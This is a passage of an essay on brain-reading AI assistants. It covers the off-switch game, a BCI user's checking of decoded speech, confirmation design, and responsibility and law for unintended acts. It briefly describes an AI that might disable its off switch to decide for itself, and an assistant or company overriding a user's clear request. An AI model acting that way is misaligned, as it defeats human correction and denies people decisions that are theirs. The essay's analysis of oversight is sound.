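Their model is an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn about it from what the person does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind this approach: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

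In the off-switch game, an AI considers an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the AI doesn't. The AI can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that ordering dinner is worth 10 to Ruth and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Ordering at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because Ruth allows the good order and stops the bad one. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

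Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0)}

The first quantity is the average gain the AI would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the average loss it would risk by acting. Here they are 7 and 6, so waiting gains 6, the smaller of the two. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is the act-or-ask rule with no penalty for asking.

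The AI gains by waiting for the person's choice because that choice is linked to what is good for them. If lightning triggered the off switch instead, and was as likely to strike during a good action as during a bad one, the AI would learn nothing by waiting and would have no reason to wait.

The result also fails if people often choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They model ordinary human error by assuming that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the AI's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then

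Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| P(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. P(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. Waiting helps when the AI is very uncertain and the person's choices reflect what is good for them, but not when the AI is fairly sure and the person overrules it more or less at random.

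When a brain-reading assistant misreads its user's answer, the harm is the same as if the user had chosen badly. Suppose Ruth always knows what she wants, but the device mistakes her "yes" for "no", or the reverse, in a fraction *e* of cases. The table uses the same values of 10 and −20 to show how reliable the answer must be for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Chance the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the device never misreads her | Waiting pays if *e* is below |
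|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An assistant that is 99% sure has no reason to wait for an answer that the device gets wrong 3% of the time. Skipping the question is reasonable for a moderate harm like this one if that confidence is justified, but an overconfident assistant will dismiss the corrections it needs. A clear "stop" signal is easier for Ruth to use and gives the assistant a stronger reason to listen.

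Brain data could also weaken the result by giving the AI another source of information. In the game, the person's decision about the switch is the only new information the AI can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If a headset recorded Ruth's reactions all evening, an assistant might treat the recording as a substitute for her answer.

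The AI needs to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants. When a decoder reports 95% confidence, it should be right 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating an AI's uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later work disagrees about how to model a person who chooses badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first sets the value of the action and the AI has only beliefs about that value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that this version treats an irrational person as someone trying to make things as bad as possible for themselves. That description doesn't fit Ruth at ten o'clock, when either her craving or her resolution could be the mistake. An assistant that was sure the craving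 was the mistake would have a reason to ignore her "yes", and if the assistant was wrong, it would have taken the decision away from her.

### How Casey Harrell checks what he says

Card and colleagues followed Casey Harrell, the man with ALS in the home-use study, for nearly two years, which is the longest record of someone checking decoded speech in daily life. At first, he could use the system only when a researcher was present, which limited him to a few sessions a week. From day 281 after the operation, his care partners could connect it themselves in about 20 minutes. He then used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day.

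By the end of the study he had run the system for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced 183,060 sentences, or almost two million words. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with six or seven words a minute using his older methods, a head-controlled mouse and interpreters who knew his speech well. He used the implant to talk to his family and friends, send messages and keep a full-time job.

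Harrell's speech decoder runs continuously, so he doesn't have to switch anything on before he speaks. When it detects that he is trying to speak, it shows the decoded words on the screen one by one. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that he ends the sentence by selecting a "Done" button or pausing for six seconds. The software then processes the whole sentence again, which usually takes about two more seconds with the newer decoder.

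He can now fix the sentence and rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect before he has the computer speak or type it. This check doesn't keep his drafts private, because people beside him can read the screen while he is still forming a sentence.

He nearly always makes these selections with his eyes. A camera tracks his gaze, and he presses a button by looking at it for half a second to a second. The buttons are large, and the software shifts the tracked gaze point towards the centre of any nearby button. In a test with large tiles, he selected targets faster by gaze than with the cursor he controls from his motor cortex (2.59 against 1.67 bits per second). With small tiles the cursor was much better (2.90 against 0.80), so he uses it for his own computer, where the buttons are small.

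The researchers redesigned the correction process several times. At first, Harrell had to repeat the whole sentence if one word was wrong, which proved impractical. They next offered him alternative sentences, then alternatives for single words, and finally both on one screen where he could also add, delete and type words. Across these three screens, his average correction time rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds. The share of the sentences he tried to correct that ended up fully correct was 40%, then 41%, then 59%.

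Most of the mistakes he fixed were small. He changed an average of 1.33 words in each of the 23,566 sentences he corrected, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the study. When he worked word by word, he took an average of 46 seconds per sentence, and the sentences averaged 18 words. At his usual rate, he could say 18 words in less than half that time.

Harrell decides how much checking to do. He told the researchers that he normally tries to fix a sentence with one mistake but gives up on one that is "hot garbage". He turns the rating screen off three or four times a week, because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or he needs to speak quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences.

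He also gave up some accuracy for speed and comfort. The system was over 99% accurate on prompted sentences when he tried to use his voice, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, it was 96.5% accurate at about 50 words a minute. He prefers silent speech because it tires him less, and the researchers say this choice is practical because he can correct errors.

The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that the system occasionally detected speech and produced nonsense while Harrell was nominally asleep. The voice and the typing both require a separate selection, so the nonsense would normally have stayed on the screen, but with auto-send it would have gone to an agent.

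This is strong evidence that one person can live with a review step for thousands of hours, but weaker evidence about commands to an AI. Harrell rated whether the words matched what he had tried to say, and nobody measured how often he released something he hadn't meant to. He also said that sentences of three words or fewer decode less well because the software has less context. Many commands, such as "skip the pizza", are that short.

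### Why confirmation needs a second channel

Harrell's words come from electrodes in his brain, while his approvals normally come from a camera. A stray thought would have to coincide with a stray look at the right button before the computer did anything. The chance of this is

P(error gets through) = P(false command) × P(false confirmation, given a false command)

If each check fails 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). If the same decoder reads both the command and the confirmation, and half of all false commands also trigger a false confirmation, both would fail once in 200 times (0.01 × 0.5), which is 50 times as often. This could happen if Ruth were rehearsing a conversation that included both "order a pizza" and "yes, please".

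For the always-on headset with 36 false activations an hour, the independent check would let through about one every three hours, and the related check would let through 18 an hour. A second check also means the device will miss more real commands. If it catches 95% of Ruth's commands and 95% of her confirmations, it will carry out about 90% of her commands on the first try.

Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, advise designers to find the signal each user can produce most reliably and reserve it for controlling the system. With it, the user could switch decoding off, open the correction screen or confirm a high-stakes message. Sankaran and colleagues suggest an attempted hand movement, which an implant in the speech area can distinguish well from attempted speech.

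An attempted hand movement may be the best choice for someone with no reliable movement left, but it isn't a fully separate channel. Both signals pass through the same electrodes and cables, so interference could affect both. Trying to speak also disturbed Harrell's brain-controlled cursor. A silently spoken keyword is even less separate, because the decoder that might misread the command would also read the keyword. Sankaran and colleagues also mention eye gaze, foot movements and sounds that listeners can't understand but a machine can recognise. These would keep working if the implant's signal went wrong.

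*RSVP Keyboard with inquiry preview* describes a typing system that combines EEG, a language model and a switch that people press with whatever movement they still have. The researchers tested it with 24 people without disabilities and one person with incomplete locked-in syndrome, who was almost completely paralysed. Performance and preferences varied widely. The software treats a press as more evidence of which letter the person wants. An assistant that spends money would need a stricter design in which nothing happens without a press.

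A separate channel for corrections also helps a decoder learn. *X2T* (2022) is a typing interface that treats each backspace as a sign that it chose the wrong word or action. In a pilot study with one BCI user, this raised its detection of one action from 0% to 70.2%. The method assumes that the user can backspace without using the decoder, for example by pressing a button or sipping on a tube. If the decoder also had to detect the backspaces, it could learn from corrections that the user never made.

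Harrell's system uses gaze to block commands as well as approve them. Since day 565, looking at the BCI's screen has paused the cursor on his computer, so a stray signal can't cause a click while he is reading. But eye tracking depends on the lighting and on where he sits, and one of the study's reviewers pointed out that it often fails in late-stage ALS. If he had to rely on the brain-controlled cursor instead, the two channels would be much less independent.

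### Undoing a command and detecting a mistake

An assistant doesn't always have to ask before it acts. It could hold an email for 30 seconds and send it unless the user objects, or check the user's brain signals for signs that they have noticed an error. These methods and Harrell's gaze differ in how much work they require and in what happens when the user isn't paying attention.

| Method | What the user does to approve | What happens if the user isn't paying attention |
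|---|---|---|
| On-screen review, approved by gaze | Reads the command and looks at a button | Usually nothing |
| Physical switch | Presses it | Usually nothing |
| Attempted hand movement | Tries to close a hand | Nothing, unless the decoder misfires |
| Delay with undo | Nothing | The command goes ahead |
| Error-related potential | Nothing | The command probably goes ahead |

A delay suits actions that are annoying but not disastrous to get wrong. Suppose Ruth's assistant is 95% sure that she wants to add an appointment to her calendar, and a mistake would cost 5. Adding it at once has an expected harm of 0.25, so by the earlier rule the assistant should pay 0.1 to ask. If it shows her the appointment and waits a minute, she has to do something only when it is wrong. Suppose she misses one mistake in five and each cancellation costs her 0.1. The average cost of the delay is then

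0.05 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.054

That is about half the burden of asking. The same calculation gives about 5 for the payment, which has a harm of 500, so the assistant should still ask.

False activations are a particular problem when an assistant carries out a command unless the user cancels it, because they tend to happen while the user is doing something else. If Harrell's system had used a one-minute undo window, it would have waited a minute and then sent the nonsense it decoded while he was asleep. An assistant that treats silence as consent needs some evidence that the user has seen the command, such as a glance at the screen.

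Users of speech implants may have no time to cancel what the device says. Some newer implants produce sound within a fraction of a second, and Sankaran and colleagues point out that their users may have to say another sentence to take back the last one. A device that acts on an early motor plan leaves even less time, because people can cancel a movement only until shortly before it starts.

An error-related potential is a brain response to noticing a mistake. A machine could use it to detect that something has gone wrong before the user moves or speaks. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people with no special training wear EEG caps and watch a robot choose between two objects. When the software detected an error response, the robot switched to the other object. If the software misread a response and the robot did the wrong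 thing, the person could produce a second error response. The researchers found that using both responses made detection much more accurate.

The robot had only two options, so a "wrong" signal also showed which one was right. The assistant might learn from Ruth's reaction to a draft email that she dislikes it, but not whether the problem is the recipient, the tone or a spelling mistake. She also has to see a mistake before she can react to it.

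Error signals have the same base-rate problem as command detectors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of mistakes and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct commands. If five commands in a hundred are wrong, it will flag four of them, along with nine or ten correct ones. Cancelling every flagged command would be a nuisance, because most of them are correct. It would be better to ask Ruth about them. She would get about 14 questions instead of 100, and the detector would miss only one mistake.

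A missing error signal is much weaker evidence that she approves, since she may not have looked or may have expected the wrong suggestion.

If Synchron's error signal does come before a wrong selection, a device could hold the selection back instead of having to undo it. But Synchron hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the signal would catch or how many correct selections it would block. The signal also probably comes from the same implant as the selection, in which case it wouldn't be a fully independent check.

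### The price of asking too often

Confirmation takes time that people often want to spend talking. Harrell's average sentence has about 11 words and takes him less than 12 seconds to say, so waiting for the six-second timeout makes it take about 50% longer. van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, found the same conflict throughout the literature they reviewed. Letting users read every sentence before it is released gives them control over whether anything is said, but it makes fluent conversation very difficult.

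Philosophers call this kind of control "executory". *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* explains that people have many desires and intentions they never act on, and that acting on one takes a further step. With a confirmation prompt, the user takes that step by approving the action. The prompt serves no purpose if people approve requests without reading them.

We can add this habit to the act-or-ask rule. If Ruth approves a fraction *r* of the mistaken commands the assistant shows her, asking is worth

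*pB* − (1 − *p*)*rH* − *c*

For the payment in the first table, asking is worth 18.9 if she approves no mistaken commands and 6.4 if she approves half of them. If she approves 80%, asking is worth −1.1, and she would be better off if the assistant ignored the command. Asking would still be better than paying at once, which is worth −6, but an approval screen would protect her much less than it seemed to.

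There is little direct evidence on how quickly BCI users start approving output without checking it. Harrell said that he began checking every sentence with a single mistake after the researchers told him how important it was, which suggests that people check more carefully when they know why it matters. His ratings also affect later decoding, because the software trains on sentences he has confirmed as correct. If he approved sentences without reading them, the software would train on his device's mistakes. But he was checking his own words before other people heard them, and someone approving the twentieth routine purchase of the week has less reason to look closely.

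The obvious remedy is to ask less often and make each question more informative. It is easy to say yes to "Order the usual pizza?" without thinking. Ruth would have more reason to stop if the assistant added that her brain signal had pointed to "skip". For a payment, the assistant could show the amount and the recipient and require her to press a physical button. It could control lamps and music without asking.

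Users could also change the setting to suit the occasion. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest fast, lightly checked speech for getting dressed with a carer's help, and much stricter control for discussing consent to a medical procedure. The user should make the switch, because an assistant could misjudge the occasion.

Even a perfect confirmation shows only that Ruth wants the pizza at the moment she says yes. The craving that produced the command can also make her press the confirm button, even if the button is completely separate from the brain-reading interface. She could decide at noon that any food order after nine o'clock needs a typed confirmation and a ten-minute wait. She could still order the pizza, but the craving would have to last through the wait.

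## Who answers for an act the user did not intend, and what does the law require?

Even careful confirmation will let some unintended acts through, and a few of them will hurt people. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and Arcas, 2017) describes a hypothetical case in which a paralysed man in a clinical trial controls a robotic arm by mentally rehearsing movements, which a chip in his brain records. One day he feels frustrated with the research team. Later, the robotic hand takes a cup from a research assistant, crushes it and hurts the assistant. The man apologises for what he says must have been a malfunction, but wonders whether his frustration contributed.

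A motor in the hand might have failed, or the decoder might have misclassified a gentle grip as a hard one. His anger might have made him picture the cup breaking, and the decoder might have turned that image into a command. He might even have meant to do it. People would judge him very differently in each case but, like the man with the forearm stimulator, he may not know himself what he caused.

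### Did he crush the cup?

On the most common philosophical account, an event is someone's action if their intention caused it in the right way, which excludes accidents. If a guest plans to drop a vase out of spite, but the plan makes the guest so nervous that the vase slips, the guest has not carried out the plan. If the man's frustration changed his brain signals without his deciding anything, his state of mind caused the injury but he didn't act.

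Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, argues that some BCI movements are voluntary but unintentional. When people move their own arms, the intention leads directly to the movement. Many BCIs add a step:

intention → imagined movement → movement of the device

The user may imagine more than one thing at a time, and the decoder may act on the wrong one. The man might deliberately imagine closing the hand around the cup while also picturing the cup in pieces. If the decoder acts on the second image, the result won't match his intention, even though he did the imagining willingly. For Mehta, an action is intentional only if the result matches the intention and the person can guide the movement as it happens.

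This problem is probably greatest for devices that decode imagined movements. It should be smaller, though not absent, for implants like Casey Harrell's that decode attempts to speak.

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) goes further and argues that current BCI behaviour fails the conditions for intentional physical action. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle who is responsible, because people also answer for what they do with tools. *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces* (2024) recommends treating a BCI as a complex tool. It also argues that we need not know whether the device decoded the user's intention correctly before we blame the user. That is plausible for carelessness, where blame depends on the risk the man took in using the hand. If someone accused him of hurting the assistant on purpose, his intention would matter, but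 the decoder's output would be only one piece of evidence about it.

Devices that use implicit input are a clearer case. If the hand had tightened because software detected the man's frustration, the tightening would not have been his act, any more than blushing is. Bashkansky's confusion about the plot was not an act either, although she may still be responsible for the risk she took by leaving auto-send on.

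### How much control does blame require?

In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu compare two men who each punch someone during an argument and then say they didn't mean to. Sam used his own arm, and hardly anyone would excuse him, because people normally have good control of their arms. Bob used a robotic arm that moves when he vividly imagines a movement. His denial is harder to dismiss, since he may have imagined the punch involuntarily or the decoder may have misread some other signal.

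Bob's limited control seems to reduce his blame, but because he knows it is limited, using the arm at all could be reckless. Rainey and colleagues compare him to an untrained driver. We can criticise the driver for driving at all, though it makes little sense to criticise them for choosing the wrong gear.

They resolve this tension by asking whether the person needs the device. Nina relies on a brain-controlled wheelchair for her everyday life, while Rick uses one for fun. If both accidentally hit a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk. Nina should get some leeway, much as UK employers must make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled staff. She is still to blame if she ignored the chance of hitting someone, but not if the chair malfunctioned or responded too slowly for her to correct it.

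By this standard, Ruth is closer to Rick. She can type, so if her headset sends an insult to her manager, she can't claim she had no other way to write. The distinction would be less clear if employers expected staff to wear headsets. Yuste and colleagues think people will probably face pressure to adopt technologies that enhance their abilities.

The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* cites a survey in which most BCI researchers said that users are responsible for the acts and messages they produce with a BCI. Some ethicists agree, and compare the user to a driver or a dog owner. Others would treat an unintended act as a flaw in the device. The survey is weak evidence about who should be responsible, because people who develop BCIs have an interest in the result.

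### What the user knew and what they had switched off

Miller's *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* starts with an easy case. A man at a dull meeting finds himself imagining throwing a glass of water in a colleague's face, and his prosthetic arm throws it. He didn't choose to imagine this, so he isn't to blame for the image or for what followed. The trial participant would also be blameless if frustration had merely made them picture a broken cup.

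In Miller's harder case, Terry and Barry each stand on a skyscraper with a business rival and decide to push the rival off on some future occasion. Terry drops the plan moments later. Barry would have done the same, but his BCI misclassifies his plan as an intention to act now, and his prosthetic arms push his rival to his death. Barry had learned in training that the device could make this error. The two men made the same decision, and only the malfunction made the outcomes differ, but Barry's knowledge of the risk seems to make him responsible for a death.

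Miller thinks it doesn't. The death was foreseeable, but not *reasonably* foreseeable, because Barry could have prevented it only by constantly monitoring every passing plan. Miller uses another example to argue that watching only for violent plans would not be enough. A woman is about to submit a false tax return but decides to reply to a text message first. Her BCI submits the form at once, before her guilt can stop her. People form too many plans of this kind to watch for them all.

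This is persuasive about thoughts but less so about devices. The man in the trial can't stop himself from being angry, but if he knows that anger tightens his grip, he can ask the assistant to put the cup on the table. Miller's own comparison supports this objection. Jerry's car sometimes veers to the right, and he can't afford to repair it or get to work any other way. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment when he kills a pedestrian, because he could foresee the danger when he chose to drive. Jerry needs his car too, so this is hard to reconcile with leniency for Nina.

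The table applies these ideas to the crushed cup.

| What the man knew or did | His share of the blame | Who else might answer |
|---|---|---|
| He had no way of knowing that his mood could affect the grip | Little or none | The maker or the trial team, if they should have found the problem |
| He knew, and still took the cup from the assistant's hand | Some, because an easy precaution was available | The maker or the trial team, if a warning was not enough |
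| He knew, and had turned off a confirmation step for strong grips | Probably more, unless he had a good reason | The maker, if the setting hid the risk |
| He decided to hurt the assistant | Full | Probably nobody |

A user can have good reason to turn off confirmation. Rainey and colleagues point out that an extra step before each arm movement could exhaust the user and make quick action impossible. Harrell sometimes turns off his rating screen because he has to speak in an emergency. Ruth would have a much weaker excuse for letting her assistant make payments without confirmation, because pressing a button takes her little effort.

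The man's apology makes sense even if he is blameless. Miller borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret, which a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may also regret the death, but the driver regrets having caused it. The man can likewise regret his part without accepting fault. The assistant still has an injured hand and may want compensation.

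### What criminal law counts as an act

A crime usually requires both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Many legal systems define an act as a willed movement of the body. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, defines an act as a bodily movement and doesn't treat reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary. If the man had deliberately crushed the assistant's hand by thought, his own body would not have moved, so under a literal reading of the definition he would have done nothing a court could punish. Rainey and colleagues call this outcome "rather absurd" and want the law to broaden its definition.

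*Neurobionic Revenge Porn and the Criminal Law* considers someone who uses a BCI to abuse intimate images. Criminal law covers bodily actions, failures to act and certain kinds of status, and an act by BCI fits none of these. *Committing Crimes with BCIs* (2021) examines whether the guilty act could instead be the firing of the user's neurons, the user's mental state or the electronic activity in the device.

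Each option has a difficulty. Neurons also fire during involuntary thoughts, the device's electronics are not ordinarily part of the user's conduct, and treating a mental state as the act comes close to punishing a thought, which the requirement of a bodily movement has so far prevented. If the law counted any thought with an outside effect as an act, a BCI user could become liable for a fantasy just because a decoder detected it.

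A narrower definition would avoid much of this problem by counting as an act only what a person does in their mind *in order to* operate the device. Deliberately commanding the hand to crush would then be an act, while picturing a broken cup would not. Courts could deal with recklessness by looking at an earlier decision. When a driver who knows about a risk of seizures loses consciousness at the wheel, courts can already treat the decision to drive as the voluntary act. For a BCI user, the earlier decision might be to switch on a faulty arm or leave auto-send on.

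Not all legal scholars agree that there is a gap to fill. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* argues that the law already attributes misconduct through a BCI to its user, and that people who are liable for harming others this way should also be able to make decisions about their own lives this way. Someone who can communicate only through an implant has a strong interest in the law recognising what they do with it.

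### What the user and the maker might owe

The injured assistant could seek compensation without proving a crime, for example by suing for negligence. This requires showing that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence* argues that research on how well people control BCIs can help courts decide what a user should have foreseen and which precautions were available.

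American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *PL*

This formula closely resembles the earlier rule for when an assistant should ask. Suppose that confirming a strong grip has a burden of 0.1 and an injury is a loss of 500. If the hand would otherwise injure someone once in 2,000 strong grips, the expected loss is 0.25 per grip, so skipping the confirmation would be negligent. At one injury in 10,000 grips, the expected loss is 0.05 and the formula doesn't require confirmation. A user who finds each confirmation exhausting has a higher burden, *B*, which gives Nina's leeway a basis in ordinary negligence law.

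The assistant might have a stronger claim against the maker. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. US law generally recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A broken pressure sensor would be a manufacturing defect. The design might be defective if the maker could easily have limited the hand's force near people, and the warnings might be inadequate if nobody told the man that strong emotions could affect his grip.

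Decoders that keep learning make responsibility harder to assign, because the software that caused the injury may differ from what the maker sold. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may update on their own and which need a new authorisation. It also warns that fatigue, a change of medication or ageing electrodes can make a decoder confidently produce the wrong output.

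Responsibility may also be spread over several companies and people. In *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks*, Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2021) ask whether the patient, the manufacturer, the engineers, the surgeon or the neurologist who set the device should answer for what a patient does under the influence of a brain-stimulating implant. Hackers could also be involved. If an assistant acts on decoded thoughts, the suppliers of the language model and the agent may share responsibility too. If Ruth's headset turned "skip" into "order", a log that kept the brain evidence separate from the prior would help show which part of the system went wrong.

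Ruth would probably have a weaker claim than the injured assistant. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would rarely help someone who has lost only the price of an unwanted pizza. She would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring into national law, makes clear that software counts as a product, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

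### Laws that protect brain data

Most new laws on neurotechnology concern the data a device records. In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain data, and in April 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a law protecting it, according to the Council of the European Union's *From vision to reality* (2024). By November 2025, four US states had laws protecting direct recordings of nerve activity.

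These laws respond to a real problem. According to Scientific American, a 2024 analysis of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies by the non-profit Neurorights Foundation found that nearly all had complete control over the data their users provided, and most could do what they liked with it, including sell it. Yuste and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that devices should share no brain data unless the user explicitly agrees, and that governments should regulate its sale as strictly as the sale of organs.

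Nita Farahany and the ethicist Marcello Ienca fear that laws covering raw recordings miss what companies infer by combining those recordings with other data. A company could sell its conclusion that someone is depressed without selling the recording. Chile's amendment may go further, because it protects brain activity and "the information derived from it". A court could read those words to include a decoded craving.

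However, protecting information about a craving doesn't stop a machine from acting on it. Ruth's headset could decode her craving, delete the recording a second later and still order the pizza, without any company storing or selling her brain data. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests requiring devices to decode brain signals locally and send out only the resulting commands. That would be good for privacy, but an agent could still place the order using only the command.

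### Which rules cover acting on a wish?

Tom Oxley, discussing Synchron's error signal, asks whether a user will ever enable "a feature to act on their behalf without their consent". Correcting a wrong selection automatically would be faster, but the device would then be acting for the user. The table compares how the main rules and proposals treat recorded data and this kind of action.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Recorded brain data | Acting on an inferred wish |
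|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | Adopted in 2021 | Protected, along with information derived from it | Not directly covered |
| Laws in four US states | Passed by November 2025 | Protected | Not directly covered |
| US MIND Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Would require a review of how to protect it | Would set no immediate rule for devices |
| OECD and UNESCO recommendations | Adopted in 2019 and 2025 | Guidance, not binding | Guidance, not binding |
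| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Not its subject | Covered only if the system manipulates people and meets a test of harm |

Three senators introduced the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect data collected by neurotechnology. Even if Congress passed it, any limits on what a device may do would have to come later. UNESCO's recommendation can influence national laws but does not bind companies. Yuste and colleagues foresaw this weakness in international declarations and called for a convention that would define prohibited uses of neurotechnology and AI.

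The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI comes closest to regulating what a system does. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to disability. The Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation.

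But the ban covers systems that influence a person's decision, and an assistant that acts on a craving doesn't wait for the person to decide. If Ruth's assistant detected her craving and showed her pizza adverts when she was weakest, a regulator might call that manipulation, though one late pizza would hardly count as significant harm. If it placed the order itself, it would not have influenced any decision of hers.

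The AI Act also has stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as the AI in many medical devices. These requirements include human oversight, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Medical devices already have to meet safety rules, while consumer headsets are much less regulated. David Lyreskog, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that regulation of consumer devices is "a wild west".

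### A duty to act in the user's interest

In July 2025 Farahany and her colleagues proposed that developers of experimental and consumer BCIs should owe their users a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another person's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients. The duty would apply to what the device does. Farahany says she now worries more about what happens on the device than about what happens to the data after it leaves.

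A fiduciary duty would be most useful against conflicts of interest. If a pizza chain paid Ruth's headset company for each order, the company would have a reason to interpret doubtful signals as hunger. A fiduciary would normally have to refuse that payment, or at least disclose it and get Ruth's informed consent. The duty could also cover less obvious choices, such as making auto-send the default because it increases sales. A privacy law might not apply to either practice.

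But companies also have to make money for their investors, and a duty to users could conflict with that whenever a designer chose a default setting. Courts would struggle to judge thousands of such choices. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that an independent fiduciary, not the manufacturer, should hold patients' brain recordings. This would remove some of the conflict over stored data, but the manufacturer would still design the software that determines when to act.

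"Best interests" can also mean several things. A company might refuse to order Ruth's pizza because it thinks late meals are bad for her, even after she has clearly asked for one. Fiduciaries can't usually override a person's wishes like this, since a doctor needs a competent patient's consent and a lawyer generally follows the client's goals. A duty modelled on those relationships would require the company to respect Ruth's instructions, but it would not help it choose between her craving and her resolution when she hasn't given any instructions.

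The proposal also applies only to BCI developers, while the agent that spends Ruth's money may come from another company. The duty would be owed to the man using the device, so it would not directly protect the injured research assistant. It might even give the maker a reason to keep the man's brain recordings confidential when the assistant needed them as evidence. Negligence and product liability would still have to cover harm to people other than the user.

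Another approach is to limit which parts of the brain a device may read. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests that commercial BCIs should decode only areas that produce movement or speech, unless the user gives informed consent to broader recording. However, Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech from the motor cortex, and a craving can reach that area as a motor plan. This weakens the essay's argument that a decoder there does not read private thoughts.

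A rule about the action would be more direct. Regulators could require a separate confirmation before any brain-reading device spends money or sends a message, wherever its sensors are. People who depend on an implant to speak would need an exception for conversation.
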